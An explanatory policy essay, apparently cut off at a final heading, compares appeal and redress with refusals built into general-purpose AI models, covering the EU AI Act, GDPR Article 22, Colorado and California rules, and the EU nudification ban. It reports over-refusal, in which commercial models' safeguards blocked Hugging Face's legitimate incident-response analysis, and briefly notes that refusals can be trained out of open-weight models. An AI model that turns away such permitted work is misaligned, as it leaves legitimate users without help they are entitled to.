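# Appeal and redress after harm, or refusal by design: two ways to govern general-purpose AI models

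## The two approaches and the people they protect

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and people other than its developer build it into many products. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The same model may draft letters for one customer and help a government office sort applications for another. Governments have two broad ways of dealing with the harm that these models do, or help people do. They can give injured people a way to object, appeal and collect compensation, or they can require developers to build models that refuse misuse. Most advocates of either approach accept some of the other, but they disagree about which should be the main protection against which harms.

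The two approaches are usually called ex post and ex ante. An ex ante rule applies before any harm occurs, for example a rule about how a company must build a model. An ex post rule, such as one on appeals or lawsuits, applies after a decision or a harm. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers, lists licensing, testing before release and restrictions on capabilities among the preventive measures, and incident reporting and duties to take content down among the responsive ones. It counts tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, as both preventive and responsive, because a court awards money only after the injury, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent it. *Ex post*, a short definition from the AI Now Institute, uses the comparison of a drug company, which is liable for harm to the public after it has put a drug on sale.

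### General-purpose models and single-purpose systems

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. A provider is a person or body that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. So OpenAI is a provider, a bank that runs its customer service on an OpenAI model is a deployer, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe at home is neither. The Act calls a company that builds a system around a model a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or another company's. In arguments about general-purpose models, though, "provider"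 mostly means the company that developed the model.

A credit score comes from a different sort of system, one built for a single task, predicting who will repay. Its developers train it to reproduce the known outcomes of past borrowers, then test it on records they held back. Developer and customer often work on such a system together, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out, so both know, or can at least foresee, what harm it might do.

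A general-purpose language model is first trained to fill in missing words in enormous quantities of text, rather than to do a specific task. The resulting abilities are so broad that customers can adapt the model to almost any use by writing instructions or training it a little further. Wang and colleagues think this undermines two things that regulators had relied on, testing and legal responsibility. Testing is harder because there is no single target to measure the model against, and results for the bare model may not carry over to the product that a hospital or a bank builds on it. Responsibility is harder to assign because the law in most cases limits liability to harm that a defendant could foresee. Nobody holds telephone makers liable, for example, for crimes that people plan by phone. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since a small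 number of them control the core of the technology and decide what to release.

In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) compare these models to a Swiss army knife and give the example of a restaurant. A model that takes orders and passes them to the kitchen poses little danger, but if the owner lets the same model answer customers' questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill someone.

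### Four people whom a model can affect

The people a general-purpose AI model can harm have quite different relationships to it, and the two approaches offer them different things.

The first group is users who are harmed by a conversation. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* is about a case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A Lebanese father has sued over the death of his 15-year-old son, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes his suit as one of 33 coordinated cases against the company. These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, a report on the families' cases in San Francisco, discusses whether the law can hold a developer responsible for such a death. An ex ante limit has to work during the conversation.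 For example, the model might decline to discuss suicide methods, or stop and refer the user to a crisis line. An ex post claim belongs to the user or, after a death, to the family, who must show that the chatbot contributed to the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein note that this is difficult because so many other things affect a person's mental state.

A legitimate user whose request is refused has the opposite complaint. A model refuses when it declines a request because of its training or instructions, and over-refusal is when a model or filter turns away a legitimate request. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, encountered over-refusal in July 2026 while investigating a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team gave the logs to leading commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were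 full of real attack commands, and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and reported OpenAI's statement that a combination of OpenAI models had driven the attack. The team did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters.

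The ex ante approach can help someone in that position with safeguards that draw finer distinctions, often by checking who is asking. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, security professionals can apply for looser limits in three tiers. The company aims to decide on the basic defensive tier within two days, and an unsuccessful applicant can try again after seven. Anthropic can withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under the ex post approach, the user can appeal to the provider. *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a post on OpenAI's forum, gives one unverified account from a penetration tester, whose job is to attack clients' systems with their permission. The tester received two warnings for "cyber abuse" and says that OpenAI lifted the first on appeal and upheld the second. A lawsuit over a lost afternoon is seldom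 worth the trouble, and Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that people with small, scattered losses do badly when they have to litigate.

The decision subject, the person an organisation makes a decision about, often never uses the model. For example, a benefits agency might use a general-purpose model to summarise case files. If the summary of a woman's file leaves out a doctor's letter, the official who relies on it might cut her disability payment. Nothing would look unusual to the provider, because summarising a file is an ordinary request. The request involves no misuse, so a model designed to refuse misuse would not prevent the harm. Ex ante protection would have to come from something else, perhaps a duty to test the tool for errors before using it on claimants.

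Under the ex post approach, the claimant can appeal. Contestability is her ability to challenge the decision and have someone reconsider it. Redress means correcting the wrong, here by restoring her payments and paying the arrears. Recourse means what she could change to get a better decision next time, and it assumes the agency decided correctly this time. Advice to send more medical evidence is recourse, but it doesn't help much if her evidence was already sufficient.

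The target of a fraud is even further from the model. Wang and colleagues mention that criminals have used voice-synthesis tools to copy the speech of real people and impersonate them in automated calls. Suppose a man sends money because he hears what sounds like his daughter pleading for it. He is a third-party victim, because someone else's use of a model has harmed him and he has no relationship with its provider or deployer. He has no decision to appeal, and he may never learn which model produced the voice. A limit in the model can protect him without his knowing about it, if the fraudster's model has one. After the fraud, he can go to the police or sue, but Curl and Rozenshtein observe that ordinary enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the court's jurisdiction, which an anonymous caller abroad is not. That leaves a claim against the company that made or supplied the model,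 if the law allows one.

### What "ex post" and "ex ante" each cover

People use "ex post" for three things that work quite differently: appealing a decision, claiming compensation, and punishing whoever misused the model.

In an appeal, a person asks the body that made a decision, or someone above it, to review the decision. This suits the benefits claimant and the blocked researcher but does not help the fraud victim. The organisation has to hear an appeal where the law gives people a right to contest the decision, but otherwise it chooses whether and how to offer one.

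Compensation through liability requires an injury and someone to sue. The claimant normally has to prove that the defendant's carelessness caused the loss, though strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Coglianese and Crum find liability attractive partly because no regulator has to know beforehand which part of a model will fail. They also think it is difficult to work out whom to sue, since the candidates include the model's developer, the source of its training data, the firm that adapted it and the user who applied it badly.

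In a liability suit, a court can also judge choices that a developer made before release. The mother's complaint against OpenAI is about how the company designed ChatGPT, so a court that ruled on it would be judging a design after a death. In *Regulating Algorithms*, a paper about credit scoring and hiring, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) draw a distinction that applies here, between the stage that a rule governs and the stage at which someone checks compliance. Either can fall before training, between training and deployment, or after deployment, and the two need not match.

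Prosecutors and regulators punish misusers to deter misuse, and the victim may get nothing from the punishment. Curl and Rozenshtein stress that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity, which is a problem when offenders are hard to find. Public authorities sometimes pursue the developer instead. On 14 October 2026, eight American state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI. The states filed separately, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports large identical passages in the complaints and describes the action as coordinated.

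"Ex ante" is just as loose a term. In its narrowest sense, it refers to limits in the model. A design constraint is a limit in a model, or in the service around it, that stops it from doing certain things. Examples include refusals and filters that scan requests and answers. "Safeguard" is broader and covers any technical measure against misuse, including monitoring and account bans. Legislators could in principle require particular limits by statute, but Coglianese and Crum doubt that anyone could write detailed design rules for models like these, because regulators would have to foresee uses that surprise even the developers.

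A rule governing the developer's process lets the company choose the limits. Coglianese and Crum call this management-based regulation. The developer must draw up a plan for finding and monitoring risks, act on it, and keep records that auditors can inspect. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which became law in September and December 2025, roughly fit this description. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, both require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and impose civil penalties on those who don't. The reporting duty begins only after something has gone wrong, so even these statutes are partly ex post.

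Licensing goes further than either, because a company may not put a model on the market until an authority has approved it. Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) favour this for high-risk AI in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, arguing that after-the-fact tools have let foreseeable problems harm vulnerable people who then had few or no ways to obtain a remedy. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would not have required a licence. According to Wang and colleagues, it would have required developers to assess, before making a model public, whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm.

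### Where the approaches part

Some of the disagreement depends on the type of harm. Curl and Rozenshtein single out whether people can reverse it, how fast it arrives and who bears the burden in the meantime. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure leaves little time to respond, while a biased lending system does its damage slowly. Developers pay for prevention at first, but usually pass the cost on to their customers. Waiting leaves victims to bear the loss while they pursue a claim. Prevention, however, depends on predicting the harm, and a rule based on a poor prediction may also block a good deal of useful activity.

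The rest depends on questions of economics, law and fact, including whether safety rules and liability work better together than either does alone, and what a person can contest when a general-purpose model played only a part in a decision. Limits in the model are worth more if refusals withstand determined attempts to get around them, and less if they turn away many legitimate users who then have nowhere to appeal. Redress depends on whether people use the appeals open to them, a question on which there is experience from public benefits, health coverage and consumer credit. It also depends on whether liability reaches the company that developed the model, or stops at a deployer or at a fraudster with no money.

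AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions as well as producing text, could change the answers to several of these questions. The European Commission considers agents to fall under the AI Act's existing definitions, since an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model. But an agent may complete a harmful action before anyone can object.

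## The case for appeal and redress

When the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban wrote *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), most American proposals for regulating automated decisions relied on impact assessments and audits, which examine a system as a whole. Kaminski and Urban argue "instead—or really, in addition" for an individual right to contest decisions in which AI plays a part. They want governments to keep the preventive measures and to give recourse to the people whom those measures fail.

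### A right modelled on due process

Kaminski and Urban model their proposal on due process, the American constitutional principle that the government may not take away someone's liberty or property without notice and a chance to be heard. Property can include welfare benefits. The principle binds only the government, but they would also give people a right to contest decisions by private companies, with procedures that can handle the speed and number of automated decisions.

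An audit is no substitute for appeal and redress, because even a good system makes mistakes. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that a tool based on probabilities will get some percentage of cases wrong even when everyone involved has acted properly. If a benefits agency's tool wrongly rejected one in fifty of 100,000 valid claims, an auditor might reasonably pass it, but 2,000 people would still lose money they are legally owed.

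An appeal can correct such errors because the claimant often knows things that the system doesn't. The official who cut the woman's disability payment had read a summary that left out her doctor's letter, but the woman knows she sent it. If the tool has dropped letters from other files too, her appeal may alert the agency. For this reason, Landau and colleagues want agencies to track the number and nature of challenges. A high rate of challenges may mean that the agency should redesign the system or stop using it.

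Other reasons for a right to appeal apply even if the appeal fails. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of contesting a decision to correct errors from its value in respecting people's dignity. On the second view, an agency owes the claimant a hearing because she is a person who can reason about her own case, even if the hearing changes nothing. Kaminski and Urban also cite the rule of law, since an organisation that never has to answer a challenge need not show that it followed the rules.

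They sort possible rights along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A contestation rule sets out the details in advance, such as the notice people must receive and the deadlines for complaints and replies. A contestation standard establishes only that people may contest, and leaves the details to whoever applies it. The second axis runs from procedure to substance. A procedural right gives people a process, while a substantive right also sets the grounds on which they can win. Combining the axes produces four types.

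A procedural rule might give the disability claimant sixty days to complain and the agency thirty days to answer. A substantive rule might also require the agency to restore the payment if it overlooked medical evidence. A procedural standard would give her only the right to challenge the decision, and a substantive standard might also require the decision to be fair. Standards adapt more easily to new technology, but they can let the company that made a decision design the procedure for challenging it. Kaminski and Urban look for lessons in working systems, including credit-card billing disputes and the American procedure for taking down material that infringes copyright.

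### What an appeal needs in order to work

Landau and colleagues drew up their recommendations after a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and lawyers who represent claimants. One participant, a woman with severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency after it began using an automated process to assess people's needs. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a shorter account by two of the organisers, mentions opaque decision letters and claims of trade secrecy among the usual obstacles.

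The recommendations start with notice. The agency must tell a claimant that an automated process played a part in her case, how the agency reached its decision, and what she would need to present to contest it. If she does contest it, the agency must be able to reproduce the decision from the same inputs, so it has to keep records of each version of the system. Reproducing a decision is hard with a general-purpose language model, because the model can answer the same question differently each time and its provider may update or withdraw it.

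An automated system's criteria must not replace those in the law. If the legal test for a benefit is "medical necessity", a claimant should be free to prove it with evidence that the system never considered. Contractors should not be able to defeat a challenge by asserting trade secrets. Before agencies introduce a system, they should test the appeal process on real cases and make sure that people with little money, education or English can use it.

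Much of this is ex ante regulation. Landau and colleagues want agencies to take contestability into account when first deciding whether to automate. They say that some machine-learning techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and that agencies should not use those that are. They also want every system to have an "off-ramp" so that the agency can go back to deciding without automation if people turn out to be unable to challenge the results. They asked the federal government to adopt binding standards, building on an October 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

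### Why people accept decisions that they can challenge

Another argument comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, which found that people judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides. They accept even an unfavourable decision more readily if they could give their side (voice), the decision-maker seemed unbiased (neutrality), officials treated them respectfully, and they received an explanation they could follow.

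Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this to AI. Abiri distinguishes legitimacy, the belief among those subject to a power that its exercise is rightful, from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. People might reject even a perfectly benevolent system. Abiri sees social media as the precedent. The platforms made it much easier to speak and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules.

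Abiri proposes "a credible second look", which would give people an easy way to file a challenge, a reviewer they recognise as impartial, published deadlines, and remedies that correct the result. An organisation's silence should not count as a denial. Abiri would also have organisations publish a register of appeals and the resulting rule changes, so that one person's complaint can improve how the next person is treated.

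The argument extends to refusals. Abiri counts the guardrails in developers' most capable models among the rules that private companies now make for the public. If that is right, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is governing its users, and they can reasonably expect some way to question a refusal.

Relying on acceptance is risky, however. Abiri cites survey research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, which found that the mere form of legality made a policy seem more legitimate to people, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. If procedure can make people more content with censorship, it can presumably make them more content with a wrong decision about their benefits. Abiri recognises that appeals could become merely for show, and proposes that providers should not be able to influence which cases a reviewer hears or withhold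 the record. Those safeguards are sensible, but the number of satisfied appellants is still a poor measure of an appeal system. A better measure is how often the reviewer finds and corrects mistakes.

### Harms that nobody predicted

The argument most relevant to general-purpose models is that appeal and redress don't require anyone to predict the harm. A preventive rule has to describe the harm it aims to prevent, at least in outline, and nobody can do that for every use of a model that drafts letters, summarises case files and answers questions about allergens. Injured people can report what happened, and a regulator, a court or the developer can then respond. Coglianese and Crum find liability attractive partly for the same reason.

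*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it. The complaints concerned misleading chatbot answers, copyright infringement, unfair educational assessments and the environmental effects of data centres, among other things. Few legislators would have foreseen all of these and covered them in one statute.

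But this source of information has large gaps, because people report only the harms that they notice and can trace to a system. A job applicant, for example, may never learn that software ranked her last. Pi and colleagues found that how well challenges went depended partly on how tangible the harm was and how clearly people could attribute it.

Waiting for reports also has a drawback, which the philosopher of technology David Collingridge described. Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do. Later its effects are plain, but so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Hirsbrunner and colleagues (2025) discuss this dilemma at length in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice*. Early ignorance is the reason for relying on complaints, but by the time they arrive, the technology may be hard to change. One answer they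 take from the legal scholar Marco Almada is to let the people a system will affect challenge its assumptions and design choices during development. That requires knowing who those people are, which is easier for a benefits tool than for a general-purpose model.

### The legal rights in Europe

European law already contains a general right to contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions where a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but it must offer safeguards. As quoted by Hirsbrunner and colleagues, these include at least the right to "obtain human intervention", to express a point of view and "to contest the decision".

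The article sets neither a deadline for an answer nor grounds for reversal, so this is close to what Kaminski and Urban call a procedural standard. They noted that regulators had given little guidance on what it requires. The word "solely" also excludes many cases, probably including those where an official reads a model's summary and then decides for herself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, separately from its proposal to amend the AI Act.

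Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education and access to essential services, but excludes critical infrastructure.

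This is a right to an explanation, but the deployer does not have to reconsider anything. An explanation would help the disability claimant if she could use it in an appeal under another law.

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the AI Omnibus, an amendment that became law that summer, did not postpone Article 86. It did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those rules will apply to the uses in Annex III only from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Until then, Article 86 has little practical effect.

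### Appeals under American state law

Colorado has moved some way from prevention towards appeal. Its 2024 AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, as the legal blog Byte Back (2026) explains. The law never took effect. After two years of delays, failed amendments and a federal lawsuit, the governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

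Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, but exempts many insurers and health-care organisations. A deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology to influence such decisions. If the outcome is adverse, the deployer has thirty days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer needs training and the authority to override the result, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output".

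These requirements for a reviewer are strong, but the deployer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People cannot use the right of correction to change opinions, predictions or scores. The statute also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or draft information for human review. A Colorado claimant might therefore have no rights under this law if a summary left out a doctor's letter, even if that summary determined the outcome of her case in practice. The law also excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

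A person whom a deployer ignores cannot sue under the statute. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company sixty days to fix a violation before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is a small budget for enforcing a right that covers most of the important decisions organisations make about several million people. People can still sue under existing rights, for example for discrimination.

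The attorney general must adopt rules on the details by the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed a first draft on 11 August 2026 and revised it on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considered too vague to plan around. EPIC, a privacy group, and two consumer and children's organisations jointly asked for stronger rules.

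California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They let consumers opt out of automated decision-making, which Colorado's law does not. But the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human reviewer. Many businesses will presumably prefer hearing some appeals to running a second, manual process for everybody who opts out. Unlike Colorado's law, California's regulations do not cover insurance or public benefits.

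### The burden on the person harmed

All of these rights work only if somebody uses them, and critics object that this puts the burden on the person least able to carry it. Landau and colleagues largely agree about the facts. People on low incomes seldom have money for a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal can mean confusing forms and time away from work or from caring for relatives. Appeal rates in public benefits and health coverage give some indication of how many people these obstacles stop.

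One reply is that people need not act alone. In the cases that Pi and colleagues studied, public-interest groups filed class actions, coordinated related claims and complained to regulators, sometimes on behalf of people who could not easily have identified the harm themselves. In Britain, students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had graded their A-levels, the school-leaving exams that determine university places. A successful challenge like this also helps people who never complained.

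The 43 cases can't show how often such efforts succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented and prominent ones. Even among these, success was often partial or reversible. Organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, withheld information or made small concessions to gain time. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, did not pay fines imposed under the GDPR, and European regulators had little leverage because the company has no establishment or assets in the EU.

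The other reply is to shift the burden of proof. Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that the system's operator should have to show that a decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. The disability claimant would then only have to say that the decision was wrong, and the agency would have to justify it with evidence. If the agency had kept no record of what the model did, it would lose. This would remove much of the technical work from the appeal and give agencies a reason to keep good records. It would not help claimants who never appeal, so it works best together with clear notices and organisations that can complain on people's behalf.

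### Harm that an appeal cannot undo

A harder objection is that a right to challenge a decision helps little once the damage is permanent. For example, a family that loses its home while waiting for back payments doesn't get the home back when the money arrives.

The law sometimes requires a hearing before a decision takes effect. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case that Landau and colleagues cite on the notice owed to claimants, the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Such a hearing belongs to the law of appeals, but it can prevent the harm. The Court did not extend the requirement to every benefit. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, it allowed the government to end Social Security disability payments before a full hearing, partly because it thought medical evidence left less room for error and disabled workers were less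 likely to be destitute than welfare recipients.

Landau and colleagues also reply that people should be able to challenge an automated system before it decides anything. They want agencies to tell the public before adopting one, so that advocates can identify problems before it treats large numbers of people unfairly.

Both replies depend on a decision-maker who can give notice and wait for an answer. A benefits agency can do that, but a fraudster with a cloned voice or someone using a model to attack a hospital's computers will not. Kaminski and Urban's right applies to decisions, so it does not help the victims of such fraud or attacks, who would have to rely on the preventive measures that the two authors want to keep.

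## The case for limits built into the model

Advocates of built-in limits point first to people an appeal can't help, such as a man who sent money to a fraudster who had copied his daughter's voice. If the software had refused to copy her voice, the man might still have his money.

Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer through the European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, made a similar argument for the ban. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. McNamara complained that the law had left victims to seek a remedy after they discovered such an image. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Now we are stopping it at source."

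### Harm that money cannot repair

Courts award compensation to put injured people, as far as money can, where they would have been without the injury. Money can replace a missed benefit payment but not a person who has died. If somebody used a model's instructions to make and release a dangerous pathogen, courts could in theory award damages to thousands of families, but only after their relatives had died.

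The harm from fake intimate images is also hard to undo. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for such material. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were online at the time. Authorities seized one of the sites, CFAKE, in June 2026, but nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for ten members.

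This argument is weaker when the harm is less serious or easier to reverse. It gives little reason to restrict a restaurant's chatbot that sometimes gets an order wrong. It also assumes that the limits hold when someone tries to get around them, which needs to be tested.

### Misusers beyond the reach of a court

A lawsuit needs a defendant whom the victim can identify, whom a court can reach and who can pay. People who misuse models often meet none of these conditions. Shultz and colleagues point out that the GDPR already forbids sexual deepfakes of identifiable people. The ban does little good in practice, because the operators of deepfake sites are anonymous or offshore, and authorities can rarely enforce the rule that foreign operators must appoint a representative in the EU.

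Even when the police catch the person responsible, that person may be unable to pay in full for the harm. A student with €5,000 who uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers might cause €5 million of damage and could pay only a thousandth of it. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weak deterrent to someone with so little to lose.

The developer of a general-purpose model is usually easy to identify and locate, and has a large income. The AI Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is established, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. These facts support making developers responsible, but a legislature could do that by making them pay compensation after harm occurs. To justify limits built into the model, advocates must also argue that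 some harm is irreversible, or give a reason to think that lawsuits against developers will fail.

### One company instead of thousands of courts

When a company runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through them, so any refusal or filter the company adds there applies at once to all users and to the products that other firms have built on the service. Courts, by contrast, deal with harm one case at a time, and each victim has to discover the harm, find a defendant, prove what happened and wait for a judgment.

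Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, shows how much can depend on one company's choice. It gained picture-editing features in late December 2025. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes the "avalanche" of sexual deepfakes of women and girls that followed. Users made and shared them directly on X. Suing those users individually would have taken years, even if they could have been found. The law professor Guido Noto La Diega says in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that existing EU law lets authorities order a platform to change or switch off such a feature.

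Building limits into a model also makes mistakes more harmful, because a badly drawn limit applies to everyone at once. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem when commercial models refused to read their logs. Open-weight models also have no single point of control, because users can run them without the developer's filters and try to train the refusals away.

### Harm that nobody traces to a model

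Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing messages that cost 100,000 people €30 each. The total loss is €3 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over €30, and the victims can't tell that a model wrote the messages. A limit that stopped the model from writing them would protect all of these people without anyone having to complain.

Several legal scholars have made this point part of a broader case for regulating AI before harm occurs. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, reviews their arguments and finds three of them strong. First, AI systems are so complex and opaque that showing what caused an injury is difficult and requires costly experts, which puts litigation out of reach for many people. Second, the harms may go unnoticed or be hard to measure, like threats to public health, and companies have little reason of their own to count them. Third, a regulator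 who shapes the design of a system can prevent injuries as well as compensate for them, and doesn't have to settle in each case who caused the harm or who could have foreseen it.

One of the scholars whom Abiri cites is Margot Kaminski, who with Urban also proposed the right to contest AI decisions.

Risk regulation works well for measurable dangers, such as threats to national security or bias in a decision tool, but Abiri considers it "a blunt and imprecise solution at best" for the influence of chatbots on what people read and believe. Even if the AI Act classed ChatGPT as high-risk, which Abiri thinks very unlikely, OpenAI would have to check its training data for bias and gaps but could still make money from its users' data and attention. The cost of compliance might make advertising more tempting.

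Limits built into the model seem to suit only harms that testers can recognise in what the model produces. A developer can train a model to refuse to undress the person in a photograph or to give instructions for culturing a pathogen, but nobody can write a similar rule against a gradual loss of trust in the news.

### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for the American government to have the power to keep dangerous models off the market. He wants advanced models to go through technical testing and auditing, and compares this to the way the Federal Aviation Administration examines aircraft designs before a crash happens. If a model falls short, he writes, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

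The proposal would apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A qualified third party, either a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects, would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of these risks. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

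The proposal does not require refusals. A developer might pass by training the model to refuse, removing dangerous material from the training data or restricting who can use the model, as long as the tests showed an acceptable risk. The four grounds also exclude most of the harms that people already suffer from AI, so the proposal would not help the man who was fooled by his daughter's voice.

Amodei runs a company that the rules would govern, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Compulsory testing does favour companies that can easily afford it. But a computing threshold would exempt most small developers, and the argument about irreversible harm doesn't depend on who makes it.

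### A law that forbids an output

Some existing and proposed laws forbid a particular output, some require the developer to follow a process, and some would require approval before release. Of these, the EU's nudification ban comes closest to requiring a model to refuse. The AI Omnibus made nudification the AI Act's ninth prohibited practice, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A second ban matters more for general-purpose models. It applies when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without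 significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The regulation's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, give examples of suitable safeguards, including refusal training, cleaning the training data, filters on requests and outputs, restrictions on use, detection of abuse, and a procedure for people to report material and have the provider act on it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them.

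The law requires a result but lets the provider choose the method. A company could comply with a good output filter and no refusal training. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, McNamara called the measure an "outright ban". That description is accurate for an app whose purpose is to undress people without their consent. A general image generator must have adequate safeguards, and its provider doesn't necessarily break the law if a single image slips past them.

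The ban leaves victims' remedies under national law in place, and the suggested safeguards include a reporting procedure, which is a small measure that operates after the fact.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000.

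Early enforcement was weak. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day. The outlet Indicator gave ten sites a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. This doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, which protects only real, identifiable people. But their main precaution seemed to be a box for users to tick to confirm that they had consent, which hardly meets the recitals' call for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture.

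NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one site, under Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Lena Schilling, an Austrian MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". The European Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification tools.

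One day is too short to judge a law, but the result shows a gap in the argument from anonymity. A preventive rule also has to be enforced against someone, and the operator of an offshore nudification site is about as hard to find as an anonymous user. The ban will probably have more effect on companies like X, which have European customers and a lot of turnover to lose.

### Laws that require a process

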